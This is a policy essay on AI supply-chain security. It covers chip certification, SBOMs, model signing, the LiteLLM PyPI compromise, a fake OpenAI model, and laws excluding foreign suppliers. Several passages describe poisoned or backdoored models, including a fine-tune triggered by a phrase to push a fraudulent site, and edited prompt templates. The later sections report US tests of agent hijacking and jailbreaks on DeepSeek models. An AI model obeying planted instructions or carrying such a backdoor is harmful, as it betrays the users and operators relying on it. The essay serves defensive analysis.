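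S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail, so until recently a buyer could learn from it only that a competent review had taken place, not which protections a device ought to have. In January 2026, OCP added S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements for each type of device. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that also promotes a testing company's services, summarises the requirements. An accelerator needs a root of trust protected against fault injection and side channels, protections that T/CSAC 024-2025 only recommends. Its firmware must reject older versions, as is also required in China, and must carry signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The root of trust must measure the firmware so that the device can report on it through attestation. If a device doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewers record whether it is still secure.

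On paper, the OCP pair requires more and calls for a deeper review. It also handles updates better, because a maker must submit each new firmware release for review if the endorsement is to cover that release. Its weakness is disclosure, since the detailed report is confidential and reviewers publish the short version only when the maker asks them to. A buyer who finds no report cannot tell whether the maker never sought a review or disliked the outcome. T/CSAC 024-2025 has no rule on publication, but it at least defines what counts as a failure.

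### Whether the tests are neutral

The argument for testing depends on any maker being able to pass. Ten of the eleven mandatory items in T/CSAC 024-2025 are ordinary engineering requirements that Nvidia or AMD could meet in the same way as Huawei. For the cryptography item, the assessor asks for a certificate from the commercial cryptography testing and certification centre of China's State Cryptography Administration and does not test the chip. A chip without the certificate does not conform, even if it meets the other ten requirements.

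The specification doesn't prevent foreign companies from applying for the certificate. But Chinese cryptographic testing emphasizes China's algorithms and standards, according to China.com's *出海合规* (2026), a promotional article about chips for cars. A foreign designer might have to add those algorithms to a chip it sells worldwide and satisfy a Chinese state body about how the chip protects its keys. Some designers would refuse, and their governments might not let them agree.

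The list of drafters raises a similar doubt. All 23 organisations on it are Chinese, and five design AI accelerators: Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's T-Head. These companies helped decide which tests would be mandatory for their own products.

Defenders can reply that every certification scheme names its own laboratories and that the companies with the most expertise usually write the rules. OCP's schemes bear this out. Microsoft says it created S.A.F.E. with Google and OCP, and Microsoft and Google both buy and design the kind of hardware it covers. Only OCP-approved reviewers can carry out a review, and one of the first three, Atredis Partners, had helped develop the method. *Hardware Secure Boot*, by Kelly, Edery and colleagues, lists the contributors to OCP's secure boot specification. Most come from American companies such as Microsoft, Google, Intel and Broadcom,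 and none comes from a Chinese chip maker.

This reply answers the objection about the drafters, but only partly answers the one about the certificate. A maker that distrusts one S.A.F.E. reviewer can hire another, in some cases from a different country, and no reviewer can fail it. But a single government office decides the Chinese cryptography item, and its decision settles the whole result. Accepting a choice of recognised national and international certificates instead would remove most of the problem without weakening the other ten items.

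Standards bodies can also let in suppliers from the other side. In May 2026 the European body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), whose model platform includes a root of trust and a trusted boot module in the accelerator. Huawei proposed the project in 2023 and led the work, according to ITBear's *华为牵头制定！ETSI发布首个AI计算平台安全要求国际标准* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. The report names BT, Qualcomm, Bosch and Germany's federal cybersecurity office among the supporters. Laboratories can also work with both sides. The article on China.com describes a Chinese laboratory authorised to test chips under both the Chinese scheme and SESIP, an international one. Chip makers save time and money by using one laboratory for both but still need both sets of results, because a SESIP report does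 not replace the Chinese tests a car maker needs at home.

Chinese state buyers can consult a separate list. On 26 May 2026, two days before T/CSAC 024-2025 took effect, two state evaluation centres published the results of a "secure and reliable" assessment that covered AI chips. Nine chips passed, all Chinese-designed and all at level I, the lowest of three. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* treats the list as an extension of the government's policy of buying domestic technology. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) lists the makers as Huawei's HiSilicon, T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads.

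Li (2026) pointed out in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* that Cambricon was missing from the list, although it had helped draft the association's specification. Its absence does not mean its chips failed. Companies choose whether to submit products, according to an anonymous source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*, and Cambricon had been on a separate state procurement list since December 2025.

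In a further round in October 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950 reached level II and Kunlunxin's M100 reached level I. Tao Ran (2026) reports in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* that results last for three years and that the assessors consider known risks, after-sales support, continuity of supply, and whether the key steps of design and production take place inside China. An American accelerator designed in California and made in Taiwan could not do well on that last criterion, however good its engineering. A foreign maker could therefore pass every test in T/CSAC 024-2025, obtain the cryptography certificate, and still have little chance of selling to the Chinese state.

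## The case for testing every component: software and model weights

A laboratory can spend weeks testing a chip because the design stays the same for years. Software changes much faster. LiteLLM, the package that attackers compromised in March 2026, had seven releases in its 1.82 series before the first malicious one. Programmers install it from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where people create about 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most packages are free, and users may know the author only as an account name.

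For software and model weights, people who favour testing want the operator to check each part before using it and again whenever it changes, rather than rely on a certificate. As with chips, publishers from any country can pass, and anyone can repeat the checks. The checks also take little effort, since a computer can confirm within minutes that a model file is the one its developer released. But most of them establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, which is easier than establishing what it will do.

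### The routine

Most of the routine appears in guidance on AI supply chains from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025). Seven foreign agencies co-signed the guidance, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The operator starts with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of what a program contains and where each part came from. An AI SBOM also lists models and datasets. One system can depend on thousands of packages, so a tool has to produce the list.

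The next step is to check who published each part, usually with a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the operator's file matches the publisher's hash, the operator has the publisher's file.

The operator then checks the listed packages against public databases of known vulnerabilities. Models need a different check first, because some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. ASD's ACSC recommends formats that hold only the weights, which it says rarely have significant downsides. It also recommends scanners that look for malicious content in models, but warns that their effectiveness is hard to verify. Harmful model files were still getting past the checks on popular sharing sites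 in 2025.

The next step is pinning, in which the operator tells its installer to use one exact version of each package and records those versions in a lock file, along with a hash for every package. The hash is needed because a version number doesn't guarantee that the files are the same. Until July 2026, a publisher could add new files to an old release on PyPI, so a thief with the publisher's credentials could have poisoned a version that people had trusted for years. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. PyPI knew of no case in which anyone had carried out this attack. For models, ASD's ACSC recommends a register of the versions that the operator has tested and approved.

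All of this must be repeated after each update. A new model version also needs performance tests, because an unexpected change in its answers may indicate tampering. Pinned packages, however, receive no security fixes until someone changes the pinned version. PyPI suggests a compromise called a cooldown, in which the installer ignores new releases for a set period, such as three days after publication, but still accepts security updates. The delay gives other people time to find malware before it is installed.

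### The CISA and G7 elements

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the G7 published a list of what an AI SBOM should contain in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls these the "minimum elements". There are 50 of them in seven clusters. Ten describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature. Others cover the system as a whole, its security measures and its performance. Half of the total falls in the three clusters that describe models, datasets and infrastructure:

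| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer; description, including known limits and the models it derives from; hash value and hash algorithm; properties, such as architecture and size; inputs and outputs; training methods; licence; external references |
| Datasets (10) | Name, identifier, description and content; hash; provenance; statistical properties; sensitivity; the software and other datasets behind it; licence |
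| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system, such as firmware, libraries and frameworks; a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists |

The working group states that its list creates no requirement, standard or law, and that it supplements the general elements for any SBOM. CISA and a larger group of agencies updated those general elements in July 2026, in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The AI elements also allow for missing information. For example, an SBOM author who has no access to the model file should enter its hash as unknown.

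The elements address component integrity much better than the other two concerns. They include the producer's name but not its country or owners, so a buyer worried about hostile direction would have to investigate those separately. No element covers how long a part will remain available. The only hardware element is a link to a hardware bill of materials. If nobody has written one, an otherwise complete AI SBOM may list an accelerator's firmware without describing the chip itself.

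A list of parts also reveals little about behaviour. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) accept this limit in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from a US think tank that wants such lists to become standard. A modern AI system may call outside tools and look up new information while it works, so a list of what it was built from cannot show what it is doing at a given moment. The G7 group considered adding an element for how autonomously a system acts, which would have helped a buyer estimate the damage from a compromise. The group left it out because countries may deal with autonomy elsewhere, for instance in safety rules.

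### A sample entry

Suppose a company runs its support chatbot on Tarn-8B-Support, an invented open-weight model. The equally invented Tarn Lab trained the original, Tarn-8B. A second firm, Fernhill, fine-tuned it on support conversations and compressed it to fit on cheaper hardware. A shortened entry might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Tarn-8B-Support, 1.2 |
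| Identifier | fernhill/tarn-8b-support, revision 7c1e… |
| Timestamp | 14 September 2026 |
| Producers | Tarn Lab (original training); Fernhill (fine-tuning and compression) |
| Description | Answers customer questions in English and German; weak at arithmetic; derived from Tarn-8B 1.0 |
| Hash value and algorithm | 9b04…e7d2, SHA-256 |
| Properties | Transformer with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each |
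| Inputs and outputs | Text in, text out |
| Licence | Apache 2.0; weights public, training data not public |
| Dataset for fine-tuning | 40,000 support conversations from Fernhill's clients; personal data, with names removed; hash 51fa…08bc |
| Dataset for original training | Unknown |
| Infrastructure software | PyTorch, accelerator driver and accelerator firmware, each with its version |
| Infrastructure hardware | No hardware bill of materials available |

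If someone later finds a backdoor in Tarn-8B 1.0, the company can see at once from the line on descent that its own model may have inherited it. Staff can use the hash to check that the file on the servers is the one they approved. The "unknown" entry for the original training data is also useful, because it records that the company knows nothing about the data from which the model learned nearly everything.

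But if Fernhill had trained the model to recommend a fraudulent website whenever a customer used a certain phrase, only the hash in the entry would have to change, and the new hash would correctly identify the poisoned file.

### What a signature proves

An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can probably also replace the hash printed beside it, so a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to a key or account that the attacker does not control.

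The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a format for signing models. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the publisher calculates a hash of each file in the model's folder and signs the hashes with a private key. The user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed ones, and checks the signature with the matching public key. If any file differs, the check fails.

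A publisher can also sign without looking after a permanent key. With Sigstore, a free signing system, the publisher logs in to an existing account and receives a short-lived key. A public log records the signature, so others can see what that account has signed. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) credits this design with making key management much less of a burden.

A valid signature proves that someone in control of a particular key or account signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. As with secure boot, it does not show that the contents are harmless. ASD's ACSC notes that neither hashes nor signatures reveal changes made before publication. Fernhill could sign its poisoned model, and every customer's check would succeed. A stranger can also validly sign malware with their own key, so the user has to know whose signature to expect.

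Signing is less useful still when publishers sign the weights but not the files around them, as some do. These files include the templates that add text to a user's message before the model receives it. An attacker who edits a template can change the chatbot's behaviour without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind and finds that signing and checking the whole bundle prevents it. Few publishers on open model sites do so, because people there expect to edit templates freely.

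The other gap occurs when someone modifies a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning or compression produces new files, and each version needs a new hash and signature. Tarn Lab's signature on the original would therefore not verify Fernhill's version. To trust the whole chain, the company would need Tarn Lab's signature on the original, Fernhill's on the result, and some reason to believe Fernhill's account of how it changed the model.

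Large publishers have begun to sign their models. Nvidia signs all of its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to a company post cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Users have been slower to check the signatures, which offer protection only when they are checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* notes that operators still have to set up the check at download themselves.

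### LiteLLM, March 2026

The LiteLLM attack is a good test of the routine because several of those involved published what they knew. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the evidence suggests that the attackers bypassed the project's build system and uploaded two versions directly to PyPI with stolen credentials. The published accounts correct Cesarano and Monperrus, who describe the bad release as a product of that build system. Neither uploaded version had a matching release in the project's public code repository, so checking their origin could have exposed them.

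LiteLLM believes the trouble began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process that attackers had already compromised. Scanners and signing tools are part of the supply chain too, so they belong on the list of parts.

The malware was discovered largely by luck, when a computer crashed on 24 March. It belonged to an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its own product. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces the crash to a programming error in the malware. The malicious file ran every time Python started, and it started Python again, so copies multiplied until the machine failed. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which a code editor plug-in had brought in. The other malicious version, uploaded 13 minutes earlier, worked differently, and FutureSearch identified it only after reporting 1.82.8.

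PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM versions and took two hours and 32 minutes to quarantine them. FutureSearch put the figures at about 47,000 downloads and 46 minutes, and the published accounts do not explain the difference. Both attribute the rapid spread to unpinned versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* examined the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed a compromised version. LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, used pinned versions and was unaffected. A three-day cooldown on new releases would also have protected its users, as long as someone without a cooldown found the malware.

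An SBOM would not have stopped the attack, because one of the two compromised versions ran its malware during installation, before any tool could have listed it. Afterwards, a company with an up-to-date SBOM for every system could have searched them for the two version numbers, instead of searching its build logs with the scripts in LiteLLM's update. An SBOM from the previous week would have listed an older, clean version and falsely reassured the company.

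Stronger controls on publishing would have made the attack harder. PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme accepts uploads only from a named automated workflow and gives users a signed record of which workflow produced a release. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. FutureSearch argues that the scheme would have prevented the attack, because stolen upload credentials would not have been enough. That is probably right about the attack as it happened, but the attackers had already compromised a tool that ran inside LiteLLM's workflow, so they might have been able to take over the workflow itself and publish a release with a valid record.

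### A false OpenAI model, May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. A copycat soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS, with OpenAI's description copied word for word. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it reached the site's list of trending projects and installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. The security company HiddenLayer noticed it on 7 May among the most downloaded projects, and Hugging Face removed it. Glitchwire, a small technology site, reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer suspects that the attackers inflated both numbers, which would have made the copy look more trustworthy, so the number of victims is unknown.

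In this case, a signature would have helped only a user who knew whose signature to require. A check requiring OpenAI's signature would have rejected the copy, but one accepting any valid signature would have passed it if Open-OSS had signed it. An AI SBOM would have recorded "Open-OSS" as part of the identifier, where a careful reviewer might have noticed it. Hashing the weights alone would not have detected the problem, because the harmful code was in a Python script that came with the model.

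### The Chinese requirement

China has written parts of this routine into its rules for public AI services. GB/T 45654-2025 lost its clause on chip supply during drafting, but Section 5.1 keeps two duties for software and models. Operators must regularly audit the development framework, code and other components they use, focusing on open-source frameworks, and fix the vulnerabilities they find. They must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors and promptly deal with any they find, for example through further training or "machine unlearning", which aims to remove something a model has learned.

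Under the appendix to SAC/TC260's standard, an assessor checks the audits by looking for a written requirement to carry them out and records that they were done. For backdoors, the assessor looks for a technical plan and records of inspection and handling. The operator complies if these documents are in order. The standard does not specify an interval for "regular", prescribe a method, or set a minimum detection rate. The next part of the appendix, on the model's answers, does set numerical pass marks.

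Nobody can calculate a detection rate when the number of hidden backdoors is unknown, so the drafters could not have copied that approach directly. But they could have required operators to try their inspection method on sample models in which the assessor had planted backdoors, and to report how many they found. Under the current requirement, an operator can comply with a method that never finds anything.

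The standard's wording fits some operators badly, because the assessor looks for the backdoor inspection in the training records, and a company that only downloads and runs a finished model may have none. The standard also does not require a full list of parts, only that users get summary information about the models, algorithms and other components behind the service. It covers updates more fully. The assessor checks for records that the operator repeated its safety assessment after each important update, but the operator decides which updates are important.

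### Whether inventories become paperwork

Critics of inventories expect this sort of result everywhere. A supplier can fill in all 50 of the G7 elements without making its product any safer. Some elements, such as "security controls", can be filled with reassuring prose that software can't process. The supplier can enter "unknown" where the information is awkward, and the developers of the most widely used models often treat their training data as a trade secret. Staff who spend their time on forms also have less time to move pins and test updates.

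The US government has partly retreated from compulsory paperwork. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memoranda requiring software suppliers to attest to their own practices, and left each agency to judge the risk. The Commerce Department had earlier proposed that importers of certain connected-car parts file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department asked them instead to certify that they had checked their supply chains and to keep the evidence. But since 2023, makers of medical devices with cybersecurity risks have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and regulators may refuse deficient applications.

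Friedman and Leiserson accept much of the criticism. They doubt that the G7 elements can serve as a minimum, because the elements are voluntary and some are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They would start with a smaller set that most suppliers could provide now, such as names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and the models from which a model derives. They also want agreement on that set before any government makes it compulsory, because otherwise each customer will demand a different form and the paperwork will multiply.

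They reply that missing information should be listed in the inventory as a "known unknown". A customer who sees the training data listed as "unknown" can ask why, choose another model, or avoid using this one for sensitive work. Suppliers may disclose more if enough customers ask, but this is only a hope, and the largest developers are best placed to ignore such requests.

Their stronger reply is that a government or customer would require the supplier to know what is in its product and be able to answer questions about it, rather than to provide a document. For example, the supplier would have to be able to say whether the product contains a newly compromised package. It could keep its records in any form. Friedman and Leiserson admit that this relies on the supplier's word, though contract law and penalties for false claims would give the supplier some reason to be honest.

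An assessor could test that ability directly by naming a package and version, asking which of the supplier's systems contain it, and timing the answer. The LiteLLM malware was stealing passwords within minutes of installation, so an answer within the hour would let the supplier replace them while that still helped, but an answer after a week would be too late. The assessor could then check the answer against what is installed on one of the systems.

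## The case for excluding suppliers that a rival state can direct

A foreign supplier could pass all these tests of chips, software and models and still send out a harmful update on its government's orders. Supporters of origin-based exclusion would therefore bar a supplier because of its country or owners, whatever its test results.

In June 2024, the US Commerce Department prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on US policy towards Chinese AI models, explains that the department acted because Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. The department considered that risk unacceptable however well the software worked.

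### The argument and where it is weak

The argument has four steps:

1. A test covers only today's product.
2. An update can change the product tomorrow.
3. A state can compel a supplier under its jurisdiction to send a harmful update.
4. Control of the supplier therefore matters more than a clean test.

Testers can partly overcome the limits of a single test by repeating it for each new release, as S.A.F.E. reviewers do for firmware. But a buyer who waits for a review goes without security fixes in the meantime. That delay is tolerable for a chip with a few firmware releases a year and much less so for a package that changes every week.

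The danger from updates is greatest for a model on the developer's own servers. It is smaller for an accelerator, because the maker usually needs the operator to install new firmware. Downloaded weights stay as they are. Just Security acknowledges that a company can run them on American hardware without sending any data to China. The developer may still keep some control over their commercial use. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

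The claim that a rival state can compel its suppliers rests more on law than on known cases. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives officials a basis for ordering a supplier to cooperate but doesn't show that they would. A government that sabotaged its own exporters' products would probably ruin their foreign sales, so it has good reason to hold back until a war or a serious crisis. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a supplier is safe. Most governments can also give some orders to companies on their territory, so the argument depends on a political judgment about which governments are hostile, which engineers cannot make.

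The case for exclusion depends on how likely a harmful order is. Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators and there is a 1% chance each year that a foreign government disables all of them. The expected loss is 100 accelerators a year, the same as from an ordinary failure rate of 1%. But losing all 10,000 at once would shut the operator down, while it would barely notice 100 scattered failures. Over five years, the chance of at least one such order is about 5%, and many operators would pay a lot to avoid that risk. If the real figure were one in 100,000 a year, they would do better to spend the money on ordinary security. Nobody knows the real figure, and examining the accelerators does not help to estimate it.

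### Three legal routes

American, European and Chinese law all let officials exclude a supplier, but differ in how much officials must establish first. The European column describes the proposal as the Commission published it.

| | US defence act, section 1532 | EU proposal, January 2026 | China's Cybersecurity Review Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Congress named DeepSeek and High Flyer; the Secretary of Defense may add other developers | The Commission or at least three member states request a risk assessment | An infrastructure operator applies before a purchase, or the authorities open a review |
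| Decision-maker | Congress, then the Secretary | The Commission | The Cyberspace Administration's review office, with other ministries |
| Evidence required | None for the named companies; for others, a finding that their AI poses a national security risk | An assessment of key assets, threats and vulnerabilities, including foreign influence over suppliers | A review of security, supply and political risks, with no duty to publish it |
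| Scope | Pentagon systems and contractors' work on Pentagon contracts | Key digital assets in critical sectors | Purchases by critical infrastructure operators |
| Appeal | None in the section | The EU courts, under general EU law | None in the Measures |

### The American ban on DeepSeek

The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1532, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* reproduces in full, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of certain AI from the department's systems. The ban covers any AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the Pentagon.

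For other developers, Congress required the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance. The Secretary may exclude a developer's AI after finding that it poses a risk to national security, if the developer meets one of these conditions:

- it is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies;
- its home is in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
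- one of those countries has ownership, control or influence over it that nobody has mitigated.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm's guide for contractors, treats all these developers' AI as already banned, though the statute is narrower. Contractors may follow the broader reading because a false statement about compliance can bring penalties under the False Claims Act.

Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's models and their "successor" models, but it is also unclear whether an American company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model counts. A contractor would at least need to know which model its own was derived from, which an AI SBOM lists. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, testing, operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical functions.

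The ban on DeepSeek did not require any official to make a finding about the company. *Class Deviation* (Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, 2026), a Pentagon contracting memo, sets out stricter requirements for an older power over suppliers to the most sensitive military systems. To use that power, the Secretary must have a recommendation based on an intelligence official's risk assessment, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

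The defence act also requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, regardless of the supplier's nationality. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), says the framework must cover counterfeit parts, poisoned training data and tampering. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build it on existing schemes, such as its cybersecurity certification for contractors. Freshfields expected that certification scheme to survive and expand. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase, due that November, and told its buyers to remove certification requirements from contracts or revise them. Buyers may still ask contractors to assess themselves. Congress set a 30-day deadline for excluding DeepSeek, but its framework for checking other suppliers' AI was meant to build partly on a scheme that the Pentagon has since cut back.

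Companies can challenge some of the lists in court. The Chinese technology group Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, sued over its inclusion on the list of Chinese military companies. On 5 July 2026, a federal court in California temporarily spared it one consequence of being listed, a ban on Pentagon contracts with companies that share a lobbyist with a listed company. In a memo, the Pentagon told contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose, so its AI can still be excluded under section 1532.

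Neither section reaches an ordinary American business. Just Security suggests covering those businesses through a Commerce Department programme on foreign information technology. The department could designate particular developers, as it did when it banned Kaspersky, or prohibit a defined category of AI from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, as it did for connected vehicles in January 2025. For federal agencies, a bill described in Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI* would create a public list of AI from adversary countries. An owner could get a product removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced it, if a federal council agreed. Removal would therefore be available only where officials had got a product's origin wrong, and not to suppliers that had engineered a better product.

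### The European proposal

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, often called CSA2, that addresses "non-technical risks". DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) explains these as the likelihood that a foreign country will influence a supplier and so disrupt a service or compromise a product.

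The Commission planned to designate countries first and suppliers second. A country would qualify if its non-technical risks were "serious and structural", in the wording that Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* reports. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* gives some of the criteria:

- laws or practices on reporting vulnerabilities in advance, which could let a state exploit a flaw before the maker fixes it;
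- a lack of legal remedies;
- hacking groups that the state supports or tolerates.

Suppliers linked to a designated country would then generally count as high-risk, including those overseen by its companies or nationals. Officials can check the criteria for designating a country against published laws and known attacks, which makes them less arbitrary than a list of countries alone. But the criteria apply to the country and don't cover how a particular product is engineered.

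China objected to the EU's proposed laws at the World Trade Organization in June 2026. *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes non-technical risks as unreasonable and arbitrary grounds for excluding companies. In late November, EU governments dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation, according to a Politico report summarised in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reports that regulators would instead look at individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change and suggested that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

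Under the January text, officials could have decided a company's status largely from a finding about China. Without that finding, they would need to explain why the particular company is risky, based on its owners, legal obligations or past conduct. This would take longer but would give the supplier something specific to answer. The governments' retreat also shows how exclusion can disrupt supply, since a country whose companies are shut out may cut off exports in return.

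Buyers could face large costs under either version. The January text, which is not yet law, gives mobile network operators at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key assets. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that EU governments want a more flexible deadline that reflects the level of risk and the available alternatives. Bird & Bird's *EU Cybersecurity Act Proposal* warns that operators of energy networks and cloud infrastructure might also have to replace products already in use. Most of the debate has been about Huawei's telecoms equipment, but accelerators in a European data centre could fall under the rules if the Commission classed them as key assets.

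### China's review of Micron

China's Cybersecurity Review Measures apply when operators of critical information infrastructure buy network products or services that may affect national security. The current version, revised in 2021, covers servers, high-performance computers and cloud services, so it could apply to much of an AI data centre. A single review can cover supply continuity, tampering and direction of suppliers by a hostile state. Reviewers consider whether a product would expose critical systems to outside control or sabotage, and how much harm a supply interruption would cause. They also consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could cause such an interruption, and whether the supplier obeys Chinese law.

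The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used these powers against Micron, the American memory maker, in 2023. The notice opening the review on 31 March gave only general aims: protecting the infrastructure supply chain, guarding against hidden product problems and defending national security. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) translates the notice, notes how little it reveals, and asks whether China would start using such reviews to ban whole companies. Micron then earned more than 10% of its revenue in China, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023).

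The CAC announced the result on 21 May, 51 days later. It said Micron's products had "serious network security risks", as translated in Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*, or "relatively serious" ones, as translated in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron. Reuters noted that China defines such infrastructure broadly, so the order could affect sectors from telecoms to transport and finance.

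The CAC published no evidence. Its statement gave no details of the risks, as JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) notes. A US Commerce Department spokesperson said the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Experts quoted in Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* called the ban an individual case that did not target any country. The public cannot decide between these accounts because it has no evidence to check them against.

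The order stopped new purchases of Micron memory but did not require operators to remove what they already had. This is weak evidence that reviewers were worried about depending on an American supplier during a trade dispute, rather than that they had found a backdoor in the chips. But removing installed memory is expensive, and officials may have judged that a known flaw could wait. Buyers could not tell whether another maker's memory had the same problem, and Micron's customers abroad learned nothing they could use to protect themselves. Chinese authorities have since raised security suspicions about Nvidia's AI chips too.

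American legislators made more specific public accusations against DeepSeek, and outsiders can check most of them. In April 2025, eight months before the ban, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleged that the company's app sends users' data to China and creates security vulnerabilities, and that the underlying model covertly censors information, as Chinese law requires. The complaint about data concerns the app, but Section 1532 also bans copies of the model on isolated Pentagon servers, which would not send anything to China.

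### What the US evaluations found

Since then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published several tests of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first large one, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service. The results therefore concern the models, not what DeepSeek does with customers' data.

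Some of the tests measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

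Other tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Later evaluations were narrower or had more mixed results. CAISI (2026) found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but the published results cover capability and cost, not security. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5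 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. These results are a reason to worry about criminals using Kimi K3, but they don't show that the model would harm a company that used it for customer service.

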